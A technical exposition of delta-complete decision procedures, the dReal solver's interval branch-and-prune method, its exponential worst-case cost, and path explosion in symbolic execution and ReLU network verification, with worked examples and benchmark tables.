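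Together, the two halves prove the NP-completeness mentioned earlier. Adding suitable differential equations makes the problem PSPACE-complete, because approximating their solutions is already PSPACE-hard. The relaxed problem is therefore in the same complexity classes as problems that solvers often handle in practice, but any particular formula may still take a long time to solve.

### How delta-sat differs from sat, from a tolerance and from a probability

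Unlike a sat answer, a delta-sat answer does not establish whether the original formula is satisfiable, and Cao and colleagues count such results as inconclusive. If the formula describes a neural network, the user can sometimes settle the question by running the network on the input values from the solver's candidate solution. If the output is unsafe, the input is a real counterexample, regardless of δ.

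*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) builds this check into a verifier that uses a different relaxation. The verifier solves a linear program with loosened ReLU constraints to get a candidate input, then runs the exact network on it. It reports sat only if the network's output is unsafe. Otherwise, it looks for the ReLUs whose exact constraints the linear program's solution violated and uses them to decide which constraints to make exact.

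No finite decimal satisfies an equation such as x² = 2, so running the candidate cannot confirm that a solution exists. The user needs another argument, for instance that x² − 2 is negative at 1.4 and positive at 1.5, so it must be zero somewhere between them.

Ordinary numerical software also accepts small errors. An equation solver typically stops when its equations hold to within a tolerance, but if it finds no solution, one may still exist. Rounding errors can even make linear programming software report that a solvable problem has no solution. A delta-complete procedure allows error only in the delta-sat answer. Its unsat answer means that the exact formula has no solution anywhere in the domain, so an implementation must account for its own rounding errors.

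δ is the amount by which a solution may violate each constraint, measured in that constraint's own units. It is not a probability, so setting it to 0.001 does not mean that the system fails in 0.1% of cases or that the answer is 99.9% certain.

### Should a fragile system count as unsafe?

Gao and colleagues argue that a delta-sat answer is useful even when the original formula has no solution, because some perturbation of size δ would then make the system unsafe, and a system that such a small change can break is hardly safe in practice. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) applies the argument to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, and adds the condition that the choice of δ must be reasonable.

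One of their examples, a bouncing ball with air drag, shows where the argument works. Let x be the height of the ball, v its velocity, and x′ and v′ the values just after a bounce. The exact model says that a bounce happens at x = 0, with v′ = αv for some constant α and x′ = x. The weakening is

|x| ≤ δ ∧ |v′ − αv| ≤ δ ∧ |x′ − x| ≤ δ.

If the units are metres and seconds and δ is 0.01, the ball may bounce up to a centimetre above or below the floor, and its speed afterwards may be off by a centimetre per second. Real floors are uneven and real balls vary, so an engineer would want to know if such errors could cause a failure. But the third condition also lets the ball jump by a centimetre instantly, which no physical disturbance could make it do.

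The weakening also leaves out real disturbances, such as a steady wind. It lets the velocity at the end of each flight differ from its calculated value by up to δ, but a steady wind acts throughout the flight and can change the velocity by much more than that. According to the paper, the perturbation applies to the description of the system, not to its trajectories.

The correspondence is weaker still for neural networks. If the running example uses tanh instead of ReLU, its largest output on the square is 2·tanh(1), or about 1.523. The claim that y stays below 1.53 is therefore true, with a margin of about 0.007. How small δ must be to rule out a false alarm depends on how the user writes the query:

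| Query | A false alarm is possible from about |
|---|---|
| A single constraint, tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂) ≥ 1.53 | δ = 0.0068 |
| One constraint per step, with only the tanh equations weakened | δ = 0.0034 |
| One constraint per step, with all of them weakened | δ = 0.0014 |

The second row follows the definition of Brauße and colleagues, who keep linear constraints exact, and the third follows that of Gao and colleagues. All three queries describe the same network and claim. The thresholds differ because each weakened constraint contributes its own error, and the errors add up on the way to the output. Larger networks have more places for errors to enter, and large weights amplify them. A computer evaluates tanh with an error far below 0.001, so an alarm that depends on errors of 0.001 in the neurons does not reveal a physical weakness.

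Units cause a similar problem. Multiplying both sides of an equation by 1,000 leaves its solutions unchanged but makes the same δ a thousand times stricter. A single δ can also limit an error in metres in one constraint and an error in radians in another. *Descriptive Control Theory* (Gao, 2014) gives a formula with a separate error bound for each constraint, which lets the user match each bound to a real source of error. Equations that hold by definition, such as x′ = x above, could then have a bound very close to zero.

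The robustness argument also works in only one direction. An unsat answer proves that the exact system is safe, but not that it stays safe under perturbations of size δ, because a solver may return unsat in the grey area. The grid procedure did so for x² + 1 = 0. To prove robustness, the user has to write the disturbance into the formula, for example as

h₁ = tanh(a₁) + d₁, with d₁ in [−0.001, 0.001].

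An unsat answer then covers every disturbance in that range. This approach also lets the user decide where disturbances can enter and how large they can be.

The companion paper calls a formula δ-robust if weakening it does not change whether it is satisfiable. A delta-complete solver decides such formulas exactly, but where exact satisfiability is undecidable, no algorithm can test whether a formula is δ-robust. Any formula that is not δ-robust must be unsat, so such a test combined with a delta-complete solver would decide every formula.

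### What a spurious answer costs

A person who gets a false alarm spends time investigating it and may redesign the system unnecessarily. The safety claim remains unproved in the meantime. The consequences can be worse when another algorithm uses the answer.

*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (2018) studies how to find an x for which a condition holds for every y, for example controller settings that work in all situations. The algorithm keeps a box of possible values for x and uses a delta-complete solver to find a y that violates the condition. It then uses this counterexample to remove bad values of x. A spurious counterexample removes nothing, so the pruning stops after one round. The algorithm may eventually return a small box as its solution when no x in the box satisfies even the weakened condition.

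The remedy is to search for counterexamples that violate the condition by a clear margin. Suppose the condition is f(x, y) ≥ 0 and the whole search is allowed an error of δ = 0.01. The algorithm searches for a y with f(x, y) < −0.005, using a smaller tolerance of 0.001 for this query. Any counterexample it finds has f(x, y) < −0.004, so the violation is real. If it finds none, f(x, y) is at least −0.005 for every y, which is within the allowed error. In general, the margin must lie between the query's tolerance and δ.

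Gao recommends weakening the formula to confirm that a property holds and strengthening it to find parameters. Strengthening turns g(x) ≥ 0 into g(x) ≥ δ. The solver then reports either that the original formula is true or that the strengthened one is false. The first answer means that suitable parameters exist, whereas under weakening, a delta-sat answer could come from parameters that narrowly miss the requirement.

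### Choosing delta

Gao and colleagues used values of δ from 0.001 to 0.01 in their 2014 experiments on models of heart rhythm, cancer treatment, quadcopters and other systems. Recent tools for finding stability certificates use smaller values. Cao and colleagues report that FOSSIL 2.0 runs dReal with δ = 10⁻⁵, and that a method based on reinforcement learning uses e⁻¹², or about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The reinforcement learning method also requires its certificate to exceed δ, not just 0, outside a small region around the equilibrium, so an unsat answer proves a margin there.

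A smaller δ leaves less room for false alarms but can take more computation. In the grid procedure, halving δ typically halves the spacing, which multiplies the number of points by about 2ⁿ for n variables, or about 1,000 for ten variables. Actual running time can grow much more slowly. On the cancer treatment model, reducing δ from 0.005 to 0.002 increased it only from 346 to 363 seconds.

Gao and colleagues suggest starting with any δ and reducing it when necessary, at least for proving theorems, where robustness to physical errors is irrelevant. An unsat answer at any δ is final. After a delta-sat answer, the user can test the candidate and then try a smaller δ. If the formula has a solution, the solver returns delta-sat at every δ, so the user can stop only after confirming that a candidate is a solution.

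If the formula has no solution, a small enough δ will force an unsat answer as long as all ranges include their endpoints and all constraints are equations or use ≤ or ≥. This can fail for strict inequalities. For example, x² < 0 has no solution, but its weakening x² < δ holds at x = 0 for every positive δ. Brauße and colleagues note that the weakening of f(x) ≠ 0 is always true. Reducing δ cannot remove these false alarms, which also arise when a stability certificate has to be exactly zero at an equilibrium. The user has to change the query, for instance by excluding a small region around the equilibrium.

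## Interval branching and its exponential cost in the number of variables

dReal works with boxes, each consisting of one interval per variable, whereas the grid procedure from the existence proof evaluates a formula at single points. For each box, dReal calculates a range certain to contain every value a function takes on the box. If that range rules out a solution, dReal discards the box. Otherwise, it shrinks the box or cuts it in two. This method is called interval constraint propagation (ICP), or branch-and-prune.

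### Calculating with intervals

An interval extension of a function f takes a box and returns an interval that contains f(x) for every point x in the box. The simplest one, the natural extension, replaces each variable in the expression for f with its interval and each operation with an interval version:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d];
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c];
- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

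For example, suppose x is in [0, 1], y is in [1, 2] and z is in [−1, 1], and the solver needs to bound 2(x + y)z. The sum x + y lies in [1, 3], doubling it gives [2, 6], and multiplying by z gives [−6, 6]. For increasing functions such as exp and tanh, the solver only has to evaluate the function at the interval's endpoints.

The interval endpoints are floating-point numbers, so the solver rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up. According to Zufferey's slides *δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal* (2016), dReal calculates in double precision, accounts for rounding errors, and uses the interval libraries IBEX and CAPD.

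An interval extension returns an interval that contains the function's true range over a box but may be wider. If this interval excludes 0, the equation f(x) = 0 has no solution in the box. If it includes 0, a solution may or may not exist.

### Pruning and branching

Gao and colleagues illustrate pruning with the constraint x − y² = 0, where x is in [1, 2] and y is in [0, 4]. When y is in the upper half of its range, [2, 4], y² lies in [4, 16], so x − y² lies in [−15, −2]. This interval excludes 0, so the solver can cut the range of y to [0, 2] after one evaluation.

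A stronger rule, box-consistent pruning, tests one variable at a time. It keeps a value a of y only if the extension contains 0 when y is exactly a and x still has its whole interval. In the example, [1, 2] − a² contains 0 only for a between 1 and √2, so the range of y shrinks to about [1, 1.415]. Pruning can then remove nothing more, because every x in [1, 2] has a matching y in that range. The solver then has to branch, splitting one variable's interval in two and examining each half separately.

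The full loop keeps a stack of boxes that still need attention:

1. Put the initial box on the stack.
2. If the stack is empty, return unsat. Otherwise take a box from it.
3. Prune the box with each constraint in turn, and repeat until no constraint removes anything more.
4. If nothing remains of the box, go back to step 2.
5. If some side of the box is at least ε wide, split that side, put both halves on the stack and go back to step 2.
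6. Otherwise, return delta-sat.

The loop terminates because each half of a split must be at least a fixed fraction of the original interval, so repeated splitting makes every side as short as required. On x = y², the solver continues with one half after each split until the box is tiny, then returns delta-sat without processing the boxes left on the stack.

Two later papers, *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) and *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014), change the test in step 5. In both, the solver keeps splitting as long as the interval value of some constraint is at least δ wide. A flat function's interval value falls below this width on a much larger box than a steep one's, so the solver can stop sooner.

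The 2014 paper also traces a small unsat run. The constraints are y = x and y = x², with x in [1.5, 2] and y in [1, 2]. The solver branches to x in [1.7, 2], finds no solution there, and goes back to [1.5, 1.7]. It then prunes [1.6, 1.7] and [1.5, 1.6], which leaves nothing. The run shows each kind of step, but the solver did not need to branch. Over the whole box, x² is at least 2.25 and y is at most 2, so one pruning step can remove it all. The number of boxes a proof needs depends on how much each pruning step removes.

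For formulas with "or", dReal uses ICP as the theory solver in the DPLL(T) loop, a combination that Gao and colleagues call DPLL⟨ICP⟩.

### What pruning must guarantee

The loop leaves open how pruning works, and solvers use many different methods. Gao and colleagues call a pruning method well-defined if it meets three conditions for every box B and every constraint f(x) = 0:

- The result is contained in B.
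- If the result is not empty, the interval extension of f on it contains 0.
- The result contains every solution of f(x) = 0 that lies in B.

They prove that for any δ there is an ε that makes the loop delta-complete for lists of constraints if and only if the pruning is well-defined. They also prove that box-consistent pruning is well-defined.

Under the third condition, pruning never discards a solution, so if the solver empties every box, the formula has no solution and the unsat answer is correct. For delta-sat answers, the proof chooses ε small enough that every function in the formula changes by less than δ across a box with sides below ε. By the second condition, the extension of each f on the final box contains 0. The paper concludes that |f(x)| < δ throughout the box, so any point in it solves the weakened formula.

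This last step has a gap, because the extension may contain 0 even if f stays far from 0. Consider x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1] and an extension that returns [−100, 100] for every box, which satisfies the definition of an interval extension. A pruning method that never removes anything then meets all three conditions, and the loop returns delta-sat for every δ, which is wrong for any δ below 1. In their 2013 paper, Gao and colleagues add the missing requirement that the extension be δ-regular, meaning that there is a constant c such that on any box of size s, the interval it returns is no wider than the larger of cs and δ. They introduced this notion to avoid technical difficulties that Andreas Eggers and Martin Fränzle had pointed out to them.

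For the "only if" direction, Gao and colleagues drop each condition in turn and describe a method that fails:

- Without the first, pruning could return the initial box every time, and the loop would never end.
- Without the second, pruning could reduce [−1, 1] to the single point 1 for the constraint x² + 1 = 0. The loop would return delta-sat although the function equals 2 there.
- Without the third, pruning could empty every box, and the answer would always be unsat.

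These examples prove that no condition can be dropped from the list, but a method that breaks one can still give correct answers. For instance, a method could leave every box wider than ε untouched and evaluate the function only on smaller ones. This breaks the second condition on large boxes, but the loop splits those boxes and tests the pieces later, so the answers remain correct. The 2013 paper states only that well-defined pruning is sufficient, which is the guarantee a user of the solver relies on.

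### The running example in boxes

The running example is the claim that y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) stays below 2.5 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. On the whole square, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie in [−2, 2]. Each ReLU output therefore lies in [0, 2], so y lies in [0, 4], which is too wide to prove the claim.

The true maximum is 2. The bound of 4 combines x₂ = 1 in the first neuron with x₂ = −1 in the second, but x₂ cannot have both values at once. Interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a variable as if they were independent, and the resulting overestimate is called the dependency problem. For example, x − x is always 0, but its natural extension is [−1, 1] when x is in [0, 1].

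Narrower boxes reduce the error. If x₂ lies in a slice [c, c + w], the first sum is at most 1 + c + w and the second is at most 1 − c. The c terms cancel, so y is at most 2 + w on every slice.

| Width of each slice of x₂ | Number of slices | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2.25 |

At a width of 0.5, the bound still allows y = 2.5, which the claim rules out, so the solver has to bisect once more. The resulting eight slices are enough to prove the claim. The solver never needs to split x₁, even though it also occurs twice, because both sums increase with x₁ and are therefore largest at x₁ = 1.

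This calculation uses intervals only to evaluate the network forwards. The pruning step in the full loop can also work backwards from the unsafe outcome y ≥ 2.5. Suppose both neurons are active, and let b be the largest value that |x₂| can still take, initially 1.

1. Each sum is at most 1 + b.
2. Since the two sums must add up to at least 2.5, each is at least 1.5 − b.
3. Since x₁ is at most 1, the first sum can reach 1.5 − b only if x₂ ≥ 0.5 − b. In the same way, the second requires x₂ ≤ b − 0.5.

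Each round therefore lowers b by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, and the third round leaves no value for x₂. In the other three activation cases, y is at most 2 from the start, so the solver can return unsat without splitting. Proving that y stays below 2 + m for some smaller margin m would take more rounds of pruning, because each round would lower b by only m. Forward evaluation alone would need thinner slices to prove the tighter claim.

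The dependency problem also affects single neurons. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) discusses the activation function swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), whose lowest value for x between −1.5 and 5.5 is about −0.28. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the sigmoid by 0.18 and 0.996, multiplies by [−1.5, 5.5] and gets a lower bound of −1.49. The verifier auto_LiRPA uses straight lines as bounds, which keep some information about x, but it also bounds the sigmoid before the product. Its lower line drops to −1.32 at x = 5.5, where the function is about 5.5. Paulsen and Wang explain that when the tool bounds the product, it has already partly lost the information that both factors depend on the same x.

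### Why the number of boxes can grow exponentially

Only one variable needed splitting in the running example. The argument that ICP takes exponential time assumes much less favourable conditions:

1. On boxes wider than some width w, pruning removes nothing, or too little to matter.
2. The solver has to reach this width in all n variables.
3. The first two conditions hold throughout the domain, and not only near a few critical points.
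4. The solver has to deal with every box before it can answer.

If every variable ranges over an interval of length 1, the solver then needs (1/w)ⁿ boxes. With w = 1/128, which takes only seven bisections per variable, the count is 128ⁿ:

| Variables | Boxes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 128 |
| 2 | 16,384 |
| 3 | about 2.1 million |
| 6 | about 4.4 trillion |
| 10 | about 10²¹ |

A program that processed a million boxes per second would need about 51 days for six variables. A computer 128 times faster could handle only one more variable in the same time. Memory is less of a problem because the solver works on one box at a time and keeps only the unexplored halves along the current path on its stack.

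The fourth assumption holds for unsat answers but not for delta-sat ones. If a solution exists, the solver can stop at the first small box that contains it. Zufferey points out that when there is no solution, as in every safety proof, the solver may have to show that each of exponentially many small boxes is empty.

The relaxed problem is NP-hard, so probably no refinement of the method is fast on every formula. NP-hardness does not show which formulas are difficult, however, and each of the first three assumptions can fail for a particular formula.

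### The same function written in two ways

The first assumption depends on how the user writes the formula. Consider the claim that

f(x) = (x₁² − x₁) + … + (xₙ² − xₙ) + n/4 + 0.1

is positive when all n variables lie in [0, 1]. Each bracket has its minimum of −1/4 at xᵢ = 1/2, so the lowest value of f is 0.1, at the centre of the cube.

Every variable occurs twice, once with each sign. On an interval [a, a + w], the natural extension combines the smallest square, a², with the largest value subtracted, a + w. Adding the variable's share of n/4 gives a lower bound of

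a² − (a + w) + 1/4 = (a − 1/2)² − w.

The true value is never negative, so the bound can be too low by up to w for each variable. With a = 1/2 for each variable, the lower bound on f over a box of side w with one corner at the centre is 0.1 − nw, which is positive only if w is below 0.1/n. With ten variables, w must be below 0.01, and the first width below that reached by bisection is 1/128.

Larger boxes are enough further out, so 128¹⁰ overstates the total. A more careful count still grows exponentially, however. The solver can discard a box only if its side lengths add up to less than the sum of the terms (a − 1/2)² plus 0.1. Each of those terms is at most 1/4, so the average side must be shorter than 1/4 + 0.1/n. For a given average, a box has the greatest volume when all its sides are equal, so no box that the solver can discard has a volume above (1/4 + 0.1/n)ⁿ. The boxes have to fill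 a cube of volume 1, and their number must therefore exceed

(4 / (1 + 0.4/n))ⁿ,

which is always more than two thirds of 4ⁿ. This holds for every possible order and position of the splits.

| Variables | Minimum number of boxes, first form | Boxes needed, second form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 6 | about 2,800 | 1 |
| 10 | about 708,000 | 1 |
| 20 | about 740 billion | 1 |

The second form results from completing the square:

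f(x) = (x₁ − 1/2)² + … + (xₙ − 1/2)² + 0.1.

Each variable now occurs once. On the whole cube, xᵢ − 1/2 lies in [−1/2, 1/2] and its square lies in [0, 1/4]. The lower bound on f is exactly 0.1, which completes the proof without splitting for any number of variables. The solver must treat the square as a single operation. If it multiplied [−1/2, 1/2] by itself as if the factors were unrelated, it would get [−1/4, 1/4], and the dependency problem would return.

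The minimum in the first form applies to a solver that discards boxes only by evaluating f on them. With at least two variables, box-consistent pruning would initially remove nothing from the cube. It could not rule out any value of xᵢ, because the bound for each of the other variables drops as low as −3/4.

The two forms describe the same function with the same number of variables, so the exponential cost comes from combining many variables with loose bounds. Completing the square works here because the function is a sum of separate quadratics. Few formulas from real applications can be rewritten this conveniently, so verifiers usually have to tighten the bounds in other ways.

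### Hundreds of differential equations

dReal has solved problems with far more variables than the box counts suggest is possible. The 2013 experiments of Gao and colleagues include formulas with several hundred variables and differential equations. If the cost really grew exponentially with the number of variables, none of these runs would have finished.

ICP treats a differential equation as a constraint on the initial state, the elapsed time and the final state. Given intervals for any two of them, the solver can narrow the third. Suppose dx/dt = −x, so the final value is the initial value times e⁻ᵗ. The initial value lies in [1, 2], the time lies in [0, 1], and the final value must lie in [0, 0.5].

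1. Forward pruning: the final value is at least 1 · e⁻¹, so its interval shrinks to [0.368, 0.5].
2. Time pruning: even an initial value of 1 takes 0.693 time units to fall to 0.5, so the time lies in [0.693, 1].
3. Backward pruning: running the equation in reverse from at most 0.5, for at most one time unit, gives an initial value of at most 1.359. Its interval shrinks to [1, 1.359].

All three intervals are now much narrower, and the solver has not split anything. For equations without a closed-form solution, dReal uses CAPD to compute boxes guaranteed to enclose the trajectories. The paper proves that all three kinds of pruning are well-defined.

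The benchmarks ask whether a system that switches between several modes can reach a given state within a fixed number of switches. To write this as one formula, the user makes a new copy of the variables and equations for each stretch of motion between switches. These are five of the results:

| Model | Equations | Variables | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 20 | 44 | delta-sat | 43 s |
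| Atrial fibrillation | 40 | 88 | delta-sat | 699 s |
| Atrial fibrillation | 280 | 616 | delta-sat | 19,990 s |
| Electronic oscillator | 72 | 168 | unsat | 7.75 s |
| Bouncing ball with drag | 82 | 246 | unsat | 0.27 s |

The atrial fibrillation model uses four state variables to describe a heart rhythm disorder. Each additional switch adds five equations and eleven variables to the formula. Between the second and third rows, the number of switches rises from 7 to 55 and the time increases by a factor of 29. If each additional switch had doubled the time, the factor would have been about 280 trillion.

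Within each stretch, the equations determine the final state once the initial state and the duration are known, so the solver does not have to search over all 616 variables independently. Most of them only record intermediate states, and pruning narrows them as soon as the earlier ones are narrow. The second assumption of the exponential argument therefore does not hold here.

The largest runs also avoid the fourth assumption, because a delta-sat answer requires only one trajectory, and all the atrial fibrillation results are delta-sat. The unsat run with the most equations has 82, for a ball with two state variables, and took about a quarter of a second. This suggests that pruning found a contradiction almost at once, although the paper reports no box counts to confirm it. The benchmarks show that a long formula can be easy to solve, but they give little evidence about how dReal would perform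 on an unsat problem with many free variables.

### Splitting only the inputs

A solver could split only a subset of the variables if that subset determines the rest. Zitoun, Michel and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on C programs in *Bringing freedom in variable choice when searching counter-examples in floating point programs*. Their solver searches for floating-point inputs that make a program violate its specification. It is not dReal, but it also prunes and splits intervals.

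Translating a program into constraints creates a new variable for every assignment, so a short program with a loop can produce thousands. The 151 benchmarks had up to 2,813 variables but at most 51 inputs. Once the inputs have fixed values, propagation alone computes all the other variables, so a solver can split only the inputs (a restriction called RESTRICT) and still find every counterexample.

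They combined it with eight different rules for choosing the next variable to split, and gave each run one minute. Over all eight rules, the number of timeouts fell to 51. The paper's text gives the number without the restriction as 244, but the entries in its table add up to 276. The benefit varied greatly between rules, as two of them show:

| Rule for choosing the variable | Programs | Splitting any variable | Splitting inputs only |
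|---|---|---|---|
| Widest interval | 84 with a counterexample | 2,097 s, 34 timeouts | 35 s, no timeouts |
| Widest interval | 67 without | 1,796 s, 29 timeouts | 352 s, 5 timeouts |
| Most occurrences in the program | 84 with a counterexample | 93 s, 1 timeout | 35 s, no timeouts |
| Most occurrences in the program | 67 without | 461 s, 6 timeouts | 459 s, 6 timeouts |

Splitting the widest interval is the most common rule in solvers for real numbers, according to Zitoun and colleagues, and it benefited greatly from splitting only inputs. They explain that if the solver splits intermediate variables, it can explore a large tree of apparently good candidates and then reject them all when it finally considers which inputs the program accepts. The second rule, which they introduced in the same paper, chooses the variable that occurs most often in the whole set of constraints, and it already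 avoided most of this waste. With that rule, splitting only inputs still helped to find counterexamples, but it saved just two seconds on the 67 programs that have none, which are the cases that correspond to safety proofs.

SMT solvers cannot easily copy the idea, because the standard SMT input format, which dReal also reads, does not distinguish inputs from other variables. Zufferey lists two options that change how dReal chooses a variable to split, and in 2016 he put more efficient search heuristics first among future improvements.

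A box that is narrow in the inputs can still produce a wide range of intermediate values, because each step of a calculation may widen the intervals. If a network has ten layers and each can double the width, the output interval may be about 1,000 times as wide as the input interval. To get an output range no wider than t, the solver would need input boxes of width t/1,000. In general, if the calculation can widen intervals by a total factor of A, and each of the n inputs ranges over an interval of length 1, the solver needs about (A/t)ⁿ boxes in the worst case. Additional layers and intermediate variables can increase A, but the exponent depends only on the number of inputs.

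### Which variables to count

The exponent depends on how many variables the solver has to split, which can be far fewer than the formula contains. The running example has seven variables, two of which are inputs. Forward evaluation has to split only one of these inputs, and with backward pruning the solver splits none. When the inputs determine every other variable, the number of inputs is an upper limit on the exponent, but only if the solver doesn't also split intermediate variables.

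Queries with very few inputs are usually cheap, even when the functions are complicated. Paulsen and Wang use dReal to check straight-line bounds on activation functions, one neuron at a time. One of these functions is GELU, defined as

0.5x · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³))).

Z3 cannot handle this formula exactly, but dReal only has to split the range of one variable, or two for some neurons in text-processing networks. Finding and checking a pair of bounds typically takes less than a hundredth of a second, even with δ set to 10⁻⁷. One of the image networks has 2,608 neurons that need such bounds. Because each query concerns a single neuron, the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons. A single query about the whole network would have had to consider all the inputs together.

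The images in that experiment have 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 inputs. Halving every pixel's range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Such a query is feasible only if pruning or good bounds settle it with very few splits, or if the solver branches on something other than the inputs, such as whether each neuron in a ReLU network is active or inactive.

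## Path explosion in programs and ReLU networks

When a solver branches on neurons instead of splitting the input region, each neuron can double the number of cases. Ordinary programs have the same problem because every "if" statement creates two possible paths. Some of the methods programmers developed to handle this also work for networks.

### Running a program on unknown inputs

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols that stand for arbitrary inputs. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, date the technique to the mid-1970s and explain it with a small function of two integers, a and b:

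```
x = 1, y = 0
if a ≠ 0:
    y = x + 3
    if b = 0:
        x = 2(a + b)
check that x − y ≠ 0
```

The execution engine tracks the next statement, an expression for each variable, and a path condition, which lists what a and b must satisfy for the program to reach that statement. An assignment changes one of the expressions. At an "if" with condition c, the engine copies its state, then adds c to the path condition in one copy and "not c" in the other.

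This function has three paths:

- If a = 0, then x − y is 1 and the check passes.
- If a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0, then x − y is −3 and the check passes.
- If a ≠ 0 and b = 0, then x − y is 2(a + b) − 4, which could be 0.

For the third path, the engine uses an SMT solver to find values that satisfy both the path condition and 2(a + b) − 4 = 0. The solver returns a = 2 and b = 0. Random tests would almost never find this failure, because each input has 2³² possible values.

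Loops make the number of paths grow much faster. This one counts the positive entries in a list of n numbers:

```
count = 0
for i = 1 to n:
    if x[i] > 0: count = count + 1
```

The number of paths doubles with each entry, from two after the first to 1,048,576 after 20. For each path, there is a list that leads to it. Because of this growth, known as path explosion, Baldoni and colleagues consider exhaustive symbolic execution unlikely to scale beyond small applications.

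However, not every path in the program text can occur. Suppose the loop tests whether a single number x is greater than each i in turn. A number that fails x > 3 also fails x > 4, so only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations of branches are feasible. An engine that checks both branches at every "if" can drop the infeasible ones immediately. For n = 20, it makes 420 queries and ends with 21 paths. If it checked only complete paths, it would need more than a million queries.

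Another way to limit the work is to explore only some of the paths. In dynamic symbolic execution, the engine runs the program on actual numbers and records the path condition. It then negates one of the branch conditions in it and uses the solver to find an input that takes the other branch. Microsoft has run such tools since 2008, and according to Baldoni and colleagues, these tools found nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing (running programs on altered files) revealed during the development of Windows 7. Exploring some paths works well for finding bugs, but a safety proof has to cover every feasible path.

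### One branch per neuron

Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, translate a ReLU network into a program. The code for each neuron calculates the weighted sum, then uses one "if" to test whether the sum is positive. Each path through this program corresponds to an activation pattern, a record of which neurons are active.

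Once the pattern is known, every neuron is a linear function of the inputs. The path condition is then a list of linear inequalities, one for each neuron, and the output is also linear. In the running example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the two diagonals of the square separate the four patterns:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Part of the square | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
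| Active | Active | Right quarter | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | Top quarter | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | Bottom quarter | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | Left quarter | 0 | 0 |

These are the four cases that simplex checked to prove that y stays below 2.5. Linear programming finds the maximum exactly, so checking the same four cases would also prove that y stays below 2.0001.

Here every pattern is reachable by some input. With a third neuron, ReLU(x₁ − 0.5), there would be eight conceivable patterns but only seven reachable ones. No input could make the first two neurons inactive and the third active, because the first two are both inactive only if x₁ is at most 0, and the third is active only if x₁ is above 0.5.

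### How many patterns can inputs reach?

One layer of 20 ReLUs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 conceivable activation patterns, but if the network has two inputs, at most 211 of them correspond to regions of the plane.

To see why, consider the points where a neuron's weighted sum is exactly 0. With two inputs, these points form a line, and the neuron is active on one side of it. Adding lines one at a time gives the count. The k-th line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the k − 1 earlier lines divide it into at most k pieces. Each piece cuts one existing region in two, which adds at most k regions. Starting from a single region, 20 lines give at most

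1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211.

With d inputs, each line becomes a hyperplane, and the same argument works one dimension at a time. If R(n, d) is the largest number of regions for n neurons, then

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1),

because the earlier hyperplanes divide the new one into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. The solution is a sum of binomial coefficients:

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

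For 20 neurons in one layer, this gives:

| Inputs | Most regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,351 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 |

For a fixed number of inputs d, the count grows only like nᵈ. It can reach 2ⁿ only when there are at least as many inputs as neurons. A solver does not need separate checks for points on a hyperplane, because the network is continuous and each linear program can include the boundary of its region.

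Depth weakens this limit. Within each region of the first layer, the second layer's sums are linear functions of the inputs, so its neurons can divide the region along another set of lines, which can differ from region to region. Two layers of 20 neurons can therefore produce up to 211 × 211 = 44,521 regions from two inputs, while 40 neurons in a single layer produce at most 821. With d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, the number of regions grows at most like n to the power Ld (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*).

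Some networks do grow exponentially with depth. For x between 0 and 1, the function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If each layer applies t to the result of the previous one, the number of linear pieces doubles with every layer. Ten layers use 20 neurons and have 1,024 pieces, whereas one layer of 20 neurons has at most 21 pieces on a single input.

### Enumerating the reachable patterns of a network

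A verifier could list the reachable patterns once and then check every property against that list. Böing, Howar and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, tried this with dynamic symbolic execution. In their tests, inputs could reach only about 1% of the conceivable patterns.

Their first network had 19 ReLUs and therefore 524,288 patterns. Checking every complete pattern had not finished after five days. When they checked path conditions after each layer and dropped the infeasible ones, the enumeration took five hours, or 50 minutes in parallel. On a second network with 38 ReLUs, they compared the method with solvers that handle the whole network in one query:

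| Task on the 38-ReLU network | Time |
|---|---|
| List all reachable patterns, in parallel | 15 hours |
| Check one property on the list, in parallel | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
| Check the property with MathSAT, in one query | 43 minutes |
| Check the property with Z3, in one query | 5.9 days |

For a single property, MathSAT was much faster. If other properties took the same time, the list would start to save time overall at the 24th. The 1% figure probably doesn't apply to the larger network, because 1% of its patterns would be 2.7 billion, which seems too many to check in under six minutes even on a server with 72 processors. A smaller share would fit the region formula, since reachable patterns become rarer as neurons are added to a network with a fixed number of inputs and layers.

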